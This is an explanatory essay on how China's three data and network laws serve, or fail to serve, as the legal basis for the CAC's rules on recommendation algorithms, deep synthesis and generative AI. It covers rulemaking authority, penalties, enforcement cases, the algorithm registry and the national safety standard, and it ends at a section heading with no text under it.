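# China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law as groundwork for its AI rules

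## The three laws, the three AI rules and the claim that links them

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through rules that government agencies write for particular uses. The best known are a 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms, a 2022 rule on deep synthesis (the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video) and a 2023 rule on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator that is also an office of the Communist Party, drafted all three. Each opens by citing the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) as part of its legal basis. These laws cover networks, data and personal information in general, and all were in force before the CAC signed the first AI rule. This makes it natural to describe them as the groundwork for China's AI rules.

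### The three laws

The Cybersecurity Law governs the building, running, maintenance and use of computer networks in mainland China. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the full legislature's annual sessions, passed it on 7 November 2016. The vote was 154 to none with one abstention, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* on NPC Observer, a website that tracks Chinese legislation. The law took effect on 1 June 2017. It mostly addresses "network operators", which it defines as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This covers almost any firm with a website or an app. Operators must keep network logs for at least six months, require real identities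 from users who publish or send messages, obtain consent before collecting personal information, and stop and delete prohibited content. Operators of critical infrastructure such as energy, transport and finance must also store personal information and important data inside the country. An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added an article on AI.

The Data Security Law shifts the focus from networks to data, meaning any record of information in electronic or other form, including paper files. The Standing Committee passed it on 10 June 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China*, and it took effect on 1 September. It binds anyone in the mainland who collects, stores, uses, processes, transmits, provides or discloses data. Handlers abroad can also face liability if they harm China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its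 citizens and organisations. The law's central device is a grading system, set out in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), a translation from a Stanford University project. The state grades data by its importance to the economy and society and by the damage that a leak or misuse would do. Those who handle "important data" must name a person responsible for its security and send regulators periodic risk assessments. Stricter rules apply to "core" data, which bears on national security or the lifelines of the economy.

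The PIPL is the closest of the three to a European privacy law. It covers information about identified or identifiable people, but not anonymised information. It binds "personal information handlers", the organisations and individuals, including state bodies, that decide why and how to use such information. Under DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), a handler needs at least one of seven lawful grounds. The first is consent, and others include the needs of a contract, a statutory duty and an emergency. The law also applies to foreign companies that offer products or services to people in China or analyse their activities. The Standing Committee passed the law on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. NPC Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists two principal drafters, a commission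 of the legislature and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is the CAC under its Party name.

A company that runs a chatbot in China is normally a network operator, a data handler and a personal information handler at once. The three laws would therefore apply to it directly even if the CAC had written no rules on AI.

### How Chinese legal norms rank

China's national legislation has three main ranks below the Constitution. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws, which rank highest. The State Council (the cabinet) issues administrative regulations, which rank second, and ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which rank third. The three AI rules are departmental rules. They bind companies, but an agency writing such a rule has limited freedom to create new requirements.

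Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, the statute on how China makes law, departmental rules must concern the implementation of laws or of the State Council's regulations, decisions and orders. According to the English text in China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), a rule without a basis in one of these may not reduce the rights of citizens or organisations, increase their obligations, or add to the issuing department's own powers. This version of the law took effect on 15 March 2023, according to China Justice Observer's *Legislation Law of China (2023)* (2023), after the first two AI rules, but the 2015 version already contained the same limit.

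The 2021 rules, for example, oblige certain providers to file details of their algorithms in the CAC's algorithm registry within ten working days of starting a service. This is a new obligation for companies, so a higher norm has to support it. That norm could be a law, but it could equally be a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. Anyone arguing that the AI rules needed these three laws in particular has to address that alternative.

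The executive mostly polices the limit itself. Agencies must report each new rule to the State Council within 30 days, and the State Council may change or annul any rule it finds inappropriate. NPC Observer's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* explains that the legislature's Standing Committee cannot annul a rule outright. For 2023, the Ministry of Justice, which runs the review for the State Council, reported 75 problematic texts, including 23 administrative rules whose defects the authorities then corrected.

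### The three AI rules

The CAC signed the algorithm rules on 31 December 2021 with the Ministry of Public Security (the police), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the market regulator, which enforces competition law. The rules have been in force since 1 March 2022. They require providers to promote approved content, let users switch off personalised recommendations, and register algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

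The same bodies, except the market regulator, issued the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) classes them as a departmental rule. Providers must label synthetic content that might mislead the public, verify users' identities, and review both what users enter and what the system produces.

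Seven bodies issued the generative AI measures on 10 July 2023, with effect from 15 August. The CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry signed again, joined by the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's planning agency), the ministries of education and science and technology, and the broadcasting regulator. The measures set conditions on training data, personal information and generated content, but they apply only to services offered to the public in the mainland, so they exclude research and internal use.

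| Text | Rank | Issued by | Passed or signed | In force | Mainly binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Law | Standing Committee | 7 Nov 2016 | 1 June 2017 | Network operators |
| Data Security Law | Law | Standing Committee | 10 June 2021 | 1 Sept 2021 | Anyone handling data |
| PIPL | Law | Standing Committee | 20 Aug 2021 | 1 Nov 2021 | Personal information handlers |
| Algorithm rules | Departmental rule | CAC and three others | 31 Dec 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Providers of algorithmic recommendation |
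| Deep synthesis rules | Departmental rule | CAC and two others | 25 Nov 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | Providers, their technical supporters and users |
| Generative AI measures | Departmental rule | CAC and six others | 10 July 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | Providers serving the mainland public |

The CAC published the draft of each rule alone and brought in the other signatories for the final text. One reason is legal, since Article 92 of the Legislation Law calls for either a State Council regulation or a joint rule when a matter falls within the remit of two or more departments. Sheehan (2023) gives a political reason in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace: co-signing commits rival ministries to the rule and adds their capacity to enforce it.

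The opening articles of all three AI rules cite the three laws as a legal basis, along with other legislation. In DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the algorithm rules also cite a State Council regulation on internet information services from 2000, which predates all three laws. The same four texts appear in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cites the three laws and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, but not the 2000 regulation. All three lists end with a catch-all reference to other relevant laws and regulations.

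### The groundwork claim

Calling the laws groundwork for the AI rules involves three separate claims: that the laws gave the CAC and its partners the legal power to make and enforce the rules, that they put the CAC in charge, and that they supplied the rules' main concepts. Any one of these could be true without the others. For instance, an agency might cite a law for its authority but take the substance of its rule from elsewhere.

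The claim also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that the AI rules cite the laws and depend on them for part of their legal force. The opening articles, together with Article 91, largely establish this. The strong reading is that without the laws the AI rules would not exist or would look different. Citations cannot settle the strong reading, because a Chinese agency has to find some higher norm whatever its reasons for acting, and a State Council regulation on internet services had been available since 2000. Testing it means estimating what the CAC would have done without the laws, and the useful evidence for that is the history of who wanted a given provision, when they wanted it and what they modelled it on.

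The dates make the strong reading harder to defend for the PIPL than for the Cybersecurity Law, which had been in force for more than four years when the CAC signed the algorithm rules. The CAC published its draft of those rules on 27 August 2021, one week after the Standing Committee passed the PIPL. A CAC meeting approved the final version on 16 November, fifteen days after the PIPL took effect, according to the promulgation notice that DigiChina reproduces. The Party's Central Committee had called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in December 2020, before the legislature passed either of the 2021 laws. So the PIPL and the algorithm rules were probably in preparation at the same time, and the CAC worked on both. Where they are similar, the CAC may have copied from the law, or it may have put the same idea in both documents.

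### Sheehan's account of where the rules came from

Much of the history that could test the claim comes from two papers by Sheehan, who calls the method reverse engineering. Sheehan breaks the finished text of a regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then traces each one back to find out where it arose and who carried it forward. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) used state media to date the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" and found that it came into common use in 2016 and 2017, amid official attacks on a popular news app. Interviews fill some of the gaps. For example, people who had advised on the drafting told Sheehan which public controversy prompted the provisions on delivery workers.

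Sheehan arranges the findings in a "policy funnel" of four layers. The first, "real-world roots", covers changes such as a new technology or business model that create a need for policy, along with the economic and political conditions that limit the response. The second, Xi Jinping and Party ideology, determines what counts as a problem. In the third, the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over solutions. In the fourth, the Party and state bureaucracies draft the text and bargain over it. Proposals often move back and forth between layers. For AI, most of the activity took place in the world of ideas and the bureaucracies, and there is little sign that Xi personally directed the drafting.

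This scheme has no separate layer for existing statutes. A law like the PIPL could enter it as a constraint on regulators or as a tool for them, but the method is mainly used to trace where a demand or idea came from. A provision's origin is separate from its legal authority. For example, a worker-protection clause can begin with a magazine article and still need a law that authorizes it. The three laws' small role in Sheehan's papers is therefore weak evidence against the premise about authority, but it bears more directly on the premise about concepts.

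The choice of documents is also a factor. The 2023 paper covers national documents that explicitly and primarily target AI or algorithms, and Sheehan names the PIPL as an example of what this leaves out. None of the three laws is on the paper's list of notable policy documents. Its conclusion cites the Cybersecurity Law as a precedent for how China might move from narrow rules to a broad AI law, not as a source of the AI rules. The 2024 paper concentrates on the algorithm and deep synthesis rules. Neither paper sets out to prove the groundwork claim, and when Sheehan writes of the foundations of Chinese AI governance, he means those first two AI rules.

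The 2023 paper came out on 10 July, the date of the final generative AI measures, so it covers the stricter draft that the CAC had published in April. Sheehan promised a third paper on the debates that shaped the final version. It does not seem to have appeared, so the generative AI measures lack the kind of provision-by-provision history that exists for the other two rules.

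## Authority: where the CAC's power over AI comes from

To regulate AI, the CAC has to write binding rules, punish companies that break them and get other ministries to cooperate. The three laws added a good deal to its power to punish and coordinate, but much less to its power to write rules. The State Council had already put the CAC in charge of online content in 2014, and it was regulating deepfakes and recommendation algorithms before two of the three laws existed.

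### From content office to party-state regulator

The CAC began as the State Internet Information Office, which the State Council's General Office set up in May 2011. It sat inside the State Council Information Office, the government name of a Party propaganda office. Its original job, according to the legal scholar Jamie Horsley in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), was to unify several agencies' work on cleaning up the internet, manage online news and government propaganda, and punish websites. Until then, according to Quartz, several agencies had competed for control of the internet.

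In February 2014 the office merged with the staff of a new Party leading group on cybersecurity, which Xi Jinping chaired. That August the State Council reorganised it and gave it a formal mandate. The single operative sentence, translated in DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014), makes the agency "responsible for Internet information content management work nationwide", including supervision and law enforcement. It does not mention data security or algorithms. The agency kept its Chinese name and took a new English one, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

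In March 2018 the Party upgraded the leading group to a permanent commission and listed the CAC among the bodies directly under its Central Committee. A State Council notice the next day described the CAC as one institution with two nameplates and did not count it among the State Council's own components. The agency uses its state name when it issues rules or fines companies, but its Party identity comes first. In 2022 its website described its director, Zhuang Rongwen, as a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department before mentioning the CAC.

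This status creates a legal puzzle because departmental rules are issued by government agencies, and the CAC may not formally be one. Horsley points out that the PIPL refers to "CAC provisions" where Chinese statutes normally refer to departmental rules, so the CAC's rules might belong to some other category. The 2023 revision of the Legislation Law probably reduced this doubt by allowing bodies specified by other laws to issue departmental rules, but it came after the first two AI rules.

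Courts have done little to settle the matter. In 2019 a court held that the CAC's counterpart in Harbin was not an administrative organ and that nobody could sue it. A year later the Shanghai counterpart defended a lawsuit, apparently without contesting its status as a defendant. Horsley found no lawsuit against the central CAC.

### The power to write rules

Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a departmental rule can be based on a State Council decision as well as on a law. The CAC has used the 2014 notice as such a basis, for example in its 2019 rules on blockchain services (*区块链信息服务管理规定*), which also cite the Cybersecurity Law and the State Council's 2000 regulation on internet information services. The rules define a blockchain information service as one that uses blockchain to provide information to the public through websites or apps. This definition brings a new technology under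 the content mandate once someone uses it to publish. The algorithm rules similarly apply to recommendation technology when a company uses it "to provide Internet information services".

The three laws then widened the CAC's remit well beyond content:

- The Cybersecurity Law put it in charge of planning and coordinating cybersecurity work, including security reviews and the export of personal and important data.
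- The Data Security Law added the coordination of online data security.
- The PIPL added the planning, coordination and supervision of personal information protection.

Article 62 of the PIPL is the closest thing to an AI mandate in the original texts of these laws. It has the CAC coordinate other departments in several tasks, including drawing up special rules and standards on personal information for new technologies such as facial recognition and AI. This supports some provisions of the AI rules, such as the limits on how chatbot providers may keep and share what users type. But because the article concerns the protection of personal information, it would be an odd legal basis for a duty to promote mainstream values or a ban on synthetic fake news, which are more central to the algorithm and deep synthesis rules.

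Horsley finds that the CAC's direct rulemaking power remains unclear outside content and cross-border data, even though the opening articles of its rules cite all three laws. The CAC's conduct in late 2021 supports this. In October it issued draft measures on data exports alone and cited the three laws as its authority. In November it published a much broader draft regulation to implement the same laws, but instead cited the State Council's legislative plan for the year, which had assigned the drafting to the CAC. The CAC would have had less need of that assignment if it were confident that the laws let it regulate the whole field, although a State Council regulation also follows a different procedure from a departmental rule.

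Kuo's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) quotes Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, as saying that the CAC has regulatory power over online content, "which it has taken to include AI content recommendation and generation". By his account, the CAC extended its existing power over content to cover AI, and data protection is a separate part of its work.

The two views are more compatible than they first appear. If regulating content includes regulating how it is recommended and generated, the core of the AI rules falls within the area where Horsley considers the CAC's power clear. For provisions that have little to do with content, such as those on delivery workers' pay and price discrimination, the CAC would need help from other laws or agencies. Citing the three laws in Article 1 does not solve this problem, since none of them is mainly about wages or prices.

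### What the CAC did before two of the laws existed

In late 2019, almost two years before the Data Security Law and the PIPL, the CAC issued two rules that covered many of the same subjects as the later AI rules. The 2019 rules are therefore a good test of whether the CAC needed those laws to issue such rules.

The first, *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019), governs online audio and video. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued it on 18 November with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator. Anyone who uses deep learning or virtual reality to make or spread audio or video that is not real must label it conspicuously, and nobody may use these techniques for fake news. Platforms must deploy technology to detect such material and must stop transmitting any unlabelled item they find until it carries a label. A service that adds deep learning features and has media properties or a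 "social mobilization function" must undergo a security assessment. In the CAC's published answers to journalists, *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), an official named deepfakes as a reason for the rules.

The CAC issued the other rule alone on 15 December. It deals with the "ecology" of online content, meaning the overall mix of what users see. The *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (translated by Hao, 2019) require a platform that pushes information with personalised algorithms to build its recommendation model around the content requirements, and to provide for human intervention and user choice. They also encourage platforms to show approved material in prominent places such as home pages and lists of popular searches. Both ideas appear again in the algorithm rules two years later.

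The audiovisual rules cite the Cybersecurity Law, the 2000 regulation and three older rules on online news, culture and video programmes. The content ecology rules cite the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the 2000 regulation. The CAC therefore imposed labels on deepfakes and political control of recommendations without the Data Security Law or the PIPL, so neither law was necessary groundwork for those measures. The two laws may still have been necessary for what the 2019 rules lacked, such as the algorithm registry or a user's right to delete the tags that an algorithm relies on.

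The Cybersecurity Law is harder to rule out, because both 2019 rules cite it, and the audiovisual rules cite it specifically for the duty to verify users' identities. But the CAC's procedures for enforcing its content rules, which it drafted before the law existed, suggest that it would have gone ahead without the law. The draft, in DigiChina's translation, cites as its basis the 2014 notice, the 2000 regulation, a 2012 Standing Committee decision on online information and two general statutes on administrative enforcement. The final version appeared in May 2017, more than a year later. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2017), it drew on the Cybersecurity Law and took effect on the same day as that law. The CAC had started work with the authority it already had and cited the new law once it was available. I expect it would also have issued the deepfake and recommendation rules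 without the Cybersecurity Law, though this can't be tested.

### The power to punish

The laws matter more when a company breaks a rule, because departmental rules on their own allow only light penalties. Article 13 of the Administrative Penalty Law, in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), lets departmental rules specify penalties within the types and range set by laws and State Council regulations. Where no law or regulation covers the conduct, a departmental rule may create only warnings, public criticism and fines up to a limit set by the State Council, which since 2021 has normally been 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000).

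The maximum fine in the algorithm rules equals this ceiling. Under Article 31, if an existing law or regulation covers a violation, the authorities apply it. If none does, they start with a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem. A company that refuses, or whose violation is serious, faces a suspension of information updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Article 31 covers, for example, a provider that fails to register its algorithm or does not let users switch off recommendations. A company that registers with false information risks the same fine. For other duties, including those concerning minors, workers, prices and security assessments, Article 32 sets no fine and refers the authorities to other applicable legislation.

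The generative AI measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 directs authorities to punish violations under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the PIPL, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, and other laws and regulations. Where none of these covers a violation, the authorities may warn or criticise the provider, order corrections and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service.

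The three laws add fines to the AI rules only where a duty in the rules overlaps with a duty in the laws. For example, if a company trains a chatbot on personal information without consent or any other lawful ground, the PIPL allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. If the company instead fails to improve the accuracy of its training data, which the measures also require, it may be hard to find a matching offence in any of the laws. The company would then face a warning or a suspension but no fine.

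### What the CAC cites when it punishes

The best-known use of the three laws together is the case of Didi, a ride-hailing company. On 2 July 2021, two days after Didi raised US$4.4 billion in New York, the CAC announced its first cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's apps. It was not clear that the CAC had the power to review a foreign share listing, and on 10 July it published a draft revision of its review rules that would require such reviews. A year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan (US$1.2 billion) for violating all three laws, some 80,000 times the usual maximum fine under a departmental rule.

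The CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fine rested on each law. Two of the laws were not yet in force when the review began. Horsley suspects that political motives may have outweighed concerns about data security. The case is good evidence of how much the laws let the CAC do to a large technology company, but it was about data and did not involve the AI rules.

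More recent cases do involve them. On 15 September 2026 the CAC published ten enforcement cases, which Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) reproduces in full. Three of them bear on AI:

- A property company in Chongqing installed more than ten cameras at its premises and collected over 5,000 records of customers' faces, without their separate consent. It used them to identify customers and for marketing with agents.
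- A technology company in Sichuan ran a mini-program (a small app inside WeChat) that offered AI chat and image generation. It put no visible labels on its output, left the required information out of the files' metadata and did not carry out a security assessment.
- A company in Jiangsu resold access to several large AI models through two websites, also without the security assessment.

The table lists these alongside the Didi case and a labelling case from April 2026. The "2018 provisions" are CAC rules on security assessments for services that can sway public opinion, and the labelling measures are later rules on AI-generated content.

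| Case | Legal texts the CAC named | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Didi, July 2022 | Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law, PIPL | Fine of about 8 billion yuan |
| Video editor and two other AI services, April 2026 | Cybersecurity Law, generative AI measures, labelling measures | Measures included talks, correction orders and warnings |
| Face records, September 2026 | PIPL, State Council regulation on network data | Correction order, warning and fine |
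| Unlabelled AI generator, September 2026 | Deep synthesis rules, labelling measures, 2018 provisions | Order to take the mini-program offline |
| Reseller of model access, September 2026 | Generative AI measures, 2018 provisions | Correction order, warning, discipline of those responsible |

In the two September cases about generative AI services, the CAC named only agency rules and imposed no fine, whereas in the face case it named the PIPL and imposed one. The other seven cases, which concern hacked websites, data leaks and the like, follow a similar pattern. All six fines in the notice went to companies or institutions that had violated at least one of the three laws, as the penalty clauses would lead one to expect. However, the ten cases are a small sample that the CAC selected for publicity, and two companies that violated the PIPL received only warnings. Each list of legal texts also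 ends with a reference to "other" provisions, so the CAC may have relied on more than it named.

The April case is a partial exception. It concerned Jianying (the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut), an app called Cat Box and the Jimeng AI website. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026), the CAC found that all three had failed to label synthetic content properly, and it cited the Cybersecurity Law as well as its own rules. So the CAC can choose to apply one of the three laws to a labelling failure. The 2026 amendment raised some of the Cybersecurity Law's fines.

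The CAC fines companies less often than it warns them or calls them in for talks. In 2025 its local branches called in 5,811 websites and platforms for regulatory talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). These figures cover all internet enforcement, not just AI. A company that depends on the CAC's goodwill for its next product has good reason to comply after a talk, regardless of which law the official is relying on.

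### Why the CAC needs other ministries

The 2014 notice gave the CAC power over content, but no general power to coordinate the police or the industry ministry on cybersecurity. Under Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law (originally Article 8), the CAC plans and coordinates cybersecurity work, while the telecommunications, police and other authorities supervise their own fields (LexisNexis, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)*, 2025). Article 3 of the algorithm rules has almost the same arrangement, with the market regulator added, and is the clearest borrowing from the three laws among the AI rules' provisions on authority.

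The CAC's statutory role as coordinator did not guarantee cooperation. Creemers told Kuo that the CAC and the police ministry fought over data protection for years after the Cybersecurity Law, and that few regulations came out of it. The two laws of 2021 were partly meant to clarify who did what. The CAC's position in the Party probably helps it at least as much as the statutes do. It runs the secretariat of the commission that Xi chairs, which gives it direct access to the leadership. The commission's members include the heads of the main Party and state bodies in digital policy.

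Co-signing with other agencies fills some of the remaining gaps in the CAC's authority. The CAC's draft of the algorithm rules had no clause on monopolies, but the final version has one, which DigiChina links to the market regulator becoming a signatory. The police bring their own powers to punish breaches of public order. Co-signing may also resolve the doubt about whether the CAC can issue departmental rules, since the ministries that sign with it certainly can. However, the signatories do not always match the subjects the rules cover. The algorithm rules protect delivery workers' pay and rest, but the labour ministry did not sign them.

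The CAC's lead is less visible in the text of the later generative AI measures. Article 16 lists eight kinds of department, with the CAC's first, and requires each to act within its own duties. Unlike the algorithm rules, it names no overall coordinator. In 2024, Sheehan expected that other institutions, such as the science ministry, the State Council and the legislature, might take leading roles as AI governance expanded. The legal history partly supports this view. The CAC's strongest claim to regulate AI is that AI systems select and produce what the public sees online. That claim is much weaker for a model that a company uses only for its own research or in a factory, and the generative AI measures exclude both uses.

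## Concepts: what the AI rules took from the three laws and what they did not

The AI rules share a lot of vocabulary with the three laws, but that does not prove that one text came from another. Shared wording could also arise because the CAC worked on both the PIPL and the algorithm rules, or because two texts were written in response to the same public complaint. Borrowing is more likely if the later rule names the law, if the law or a published draft of it came first, or if both contain an unusual detail that older rules lack. On this evidence, the AI rules took much of their treatment of personal information from the PIPL, but they took rather little from the Data Security Law. The test for which companies must report to the CAC came from controls on online news.

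### Automated decisions and price differences

The PIPL defines automated decision-making as using computer programs to analyse or assess people's behaviour, interests, finances, health or credit and make decisions on that basis. Under Article 24, such decisions must be transparent and fair. A company that uses them for marketing or to push information must also offer an option that ignores personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights, that person may demand an explanation and reject the decision if it was made by automated means alone.

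The algorithm rules never use the PIPL's term "automated decision-making", but Article 17, in DigiChina's translation, contains much of what the PIPL says about it. Providers must let users choose recommendations that do not target their individual characteristics, or switch recommendations off. They must also explain algorithms that have a "major influence on users' rights and interests". Article 17 omits the PIPL's right to reject a purely automated decision, but adds a right to delete the tags that a system uses to personalise its recommendations.

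The PIPL is a plausible source for the duty to explain. Its second draft, public by April 2021, already contained that duty and an opt-out, as DigiChina notes, and the CAC published its draft algorithm rules four months later. The opt-out predates the PIPL. The E-Commerce Law of 2018 required online sellers that tailor search results to also offer untailored ones, and the CAC's 2019 content rules mentioned user choice without defining it.

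Article 24 of the PIPL also bans "unreasonable differential treatment of individuals in trading conditions", including prices. Article 21 of the algorithm rules bans "unreasonably differentiated treatment in trading conditions" based on consumers' habits and preferences. The similar wording suggests a common text, but the dates do not show which came first. The legislature added the explicit price ban only in the PIPL's final version, a week before the CAC's draft appeared, and the market regulator had proposed two similar bans in the preceding weeks. DigiChina connects these moves to public concern about "big data swindling", in which platforms secretly use customers' data to charge them different prices. This looks more like several agencies responding to one grievance than the CAC copying a law. The PIPL's ban still matters for enforcement, because the algorithm rules set no fine of their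 own for price discrimination.

Rules on automated decision-making have also developed separately under the PIPL. Before companies use automated decision-making, they must assess its impact on personal information, and they must keep the records for at least three years, according to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*. In April 2025, China's cybersecurity standards body issued security requirements for such decisions, effective that October (MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data*, 2025).

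### Personal information in chatbots

Article 7 of the generative AI measures is the clearest case of borrowing. Anyone who trains a model on personal information must obtain consent or, in AGORA's copy, "comply with other situations provided by laws and administrative regulations". Those situations are mainly the PIPL's other lawful grounds, which had been in force for 20 months. The article ends by requiring providers to comply with all three laws.

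The alternative to consent matters because a developer cannot ask everyone whose name appears on the web. Articles 13 and 27 of the PIPL allow a company to process, within a reasonable range, information that people have published themselves or that is otherwise lawfully public (China Briefing's English text, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The company must stop if the person explicitly refuses, and it needs consent if the processing would have a major impact on that person. It is unclear whether copying millions of posts into a training set is "reasonable".

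A national standard may be stricter than the law. It requires consent "and" compliance with other legal circumstances, according to CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "and" may be an accident of drafting or translation. In any case, a recommended standard could not remove grounds that a law provides.

Article 9 of the measures gives chatbot providers two legal roles. In one, taken directly from the PIPL, they "bear responsibility as personal information handlers" where personal information is involved. This may extend the law slightly. The PIPL distinguishes handlers from companies that process information on a handler's instructions, and a firm selling access to its model through a programming interface might claim to be one of those companies. The measures make that claim harder to defend because they count such firms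 as providers.

The other role is producer of online content, a category in the CAC's 2019 content rules. A forum mostly carries what other people write, but a chatbot company is responsible for its system's output as if it had written the text itself. This responsibility, which nothing in the PIPL creates, gives the company a strong reason to filter.

### Categories and grades

Article 21 of the Data Security Law creates a "categorized and graded protection system for data". DigiChina's editors explain that data is categorized by type and graded by sensitivity. Article 23 of the algorithm rules calls for a "graded and categorized algorithm security management system", and the generative AI measures also provide for management by category and grade.

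The criteria differ, however. Data are graded by importance and potential harm, while algorithms are graded by their influence on public opinion, the type of content, the number of users, the importance of the data they handle and how far they interfere with users' behaviour. Only the importance of the data clearly matches the law. The CAC could also have taken the method from the Multi-Level Protection System, which China already used to grade the security of computer networks and which the Data Security Law itself mentions. The law probably supplied the wording and one criterion.

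### A test made for online news

The AI rules apply their most demanding procedures only to services with "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization". An early version of this test appears in DigiChina's *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017), a translation of CAC rules for online news. News services had to assess new functions that could shape opinion or mobilise people before using them, and then undergo a second assessment by the CAC or its local office.

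In 2018 the CAC extended the test beyond news. The provisions in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) cover forums, microblogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams, mini-apps and any other service that lets the public express opinions or could incite people to particular activities. The provider assesses itself or hires a third party, then reports to the CAC and the police. It must report on a new service before launch.

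Article 1 of the 2018 provisions cites the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council's 2000 regulation and older rules on the security of international network connections. The test therefore takes part of its authority from one of the three laws, although that law contains no such test. Some items that providers must check match the law's duties, such as verifying users' identities and keeping logs. Others are political, including safeguards against "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". DigiChina observes that the government's idea of cybersecurity includes the danger of online services destabilising public opinion. On that view, the law is a natural basis for the test, but the idea for the test still comes from content control.

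The algorithm rules require providers whose services meet the test to carry out a security assessment and file an entry in the algorithm registry. Article 17 of the generative AI measures repeats both requirements. The definition fits a chatbot awkwardly, since a private conversation with a machine is not a public forum. In practice, the registry has covered a wide range of services from the start. Sheehan found that its first batch of entries, published in August 2022, included apps that recommend parenting tips.

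### How the registry became almost a licence

China has long required people and companies to file details of things such as construction projects, books and the colour of cars. Sheehan traces the earliest public call for an algorithm registry to 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The legal scholar Liu Deliang argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether Baidu had manipulated its results for money. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies.

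The CAC's own blockchain registry of 2019 is a closer precedent than either, with the same ten-working-day deadline for new services. The New York directory may have influenced what the CAC made public, since both briefly describe an algorithm's purpose and workings. There is no sign that any of the three laws inspired the algorithm registry.

Formally, the algorithm rules set up only a filing system. Article 25 requires the authorities to accept a filing within 30 working days if the documents are complete, and the provider may already be operating. Under the CAC's user manual, providers submit more information than the published entries show, including a list of training datasets, whether the input contains biometric data, and a security self-assessment. Sheehan thinks this self-assessment was probably modelled on the 2018 provisions.

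When chatbots arrived in 2023, officials began to accept filings only once they were satisfied that a model was safe, which turned a notice to the government into something close to a request for permission. The legal form stayed the same. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a departmental rule cannot create a licence, which may be one reason the CAC still calls the process filing.

Companies and regulators at first worked out what counted as safe case by case. A draft standard of October 2023 then proposed numerical limits, and the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main tests, in CSET's translation, are these:

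- The provider samples each data source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use the source. The 2023 draft had set the limit at 4 percent.
- At least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed safety risks.
- The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and must answer all others. A developer therefore cannot pass simply by making its model refuse every sensitive question.

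Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard. It is formally a recommendation, but its introduction states that it supports filing, so companies seeking a filing number have good reason to follow it. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

The authorities have since separated models from the products built on them. If a company's app calls a model that has already completed filing, the company registers the app with the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) instead. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The notice still uses the public opinion test. It also tells providers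 to display the model's name and number prominently or on the product's details page.

### News feeds, delivery workers and deepfakes

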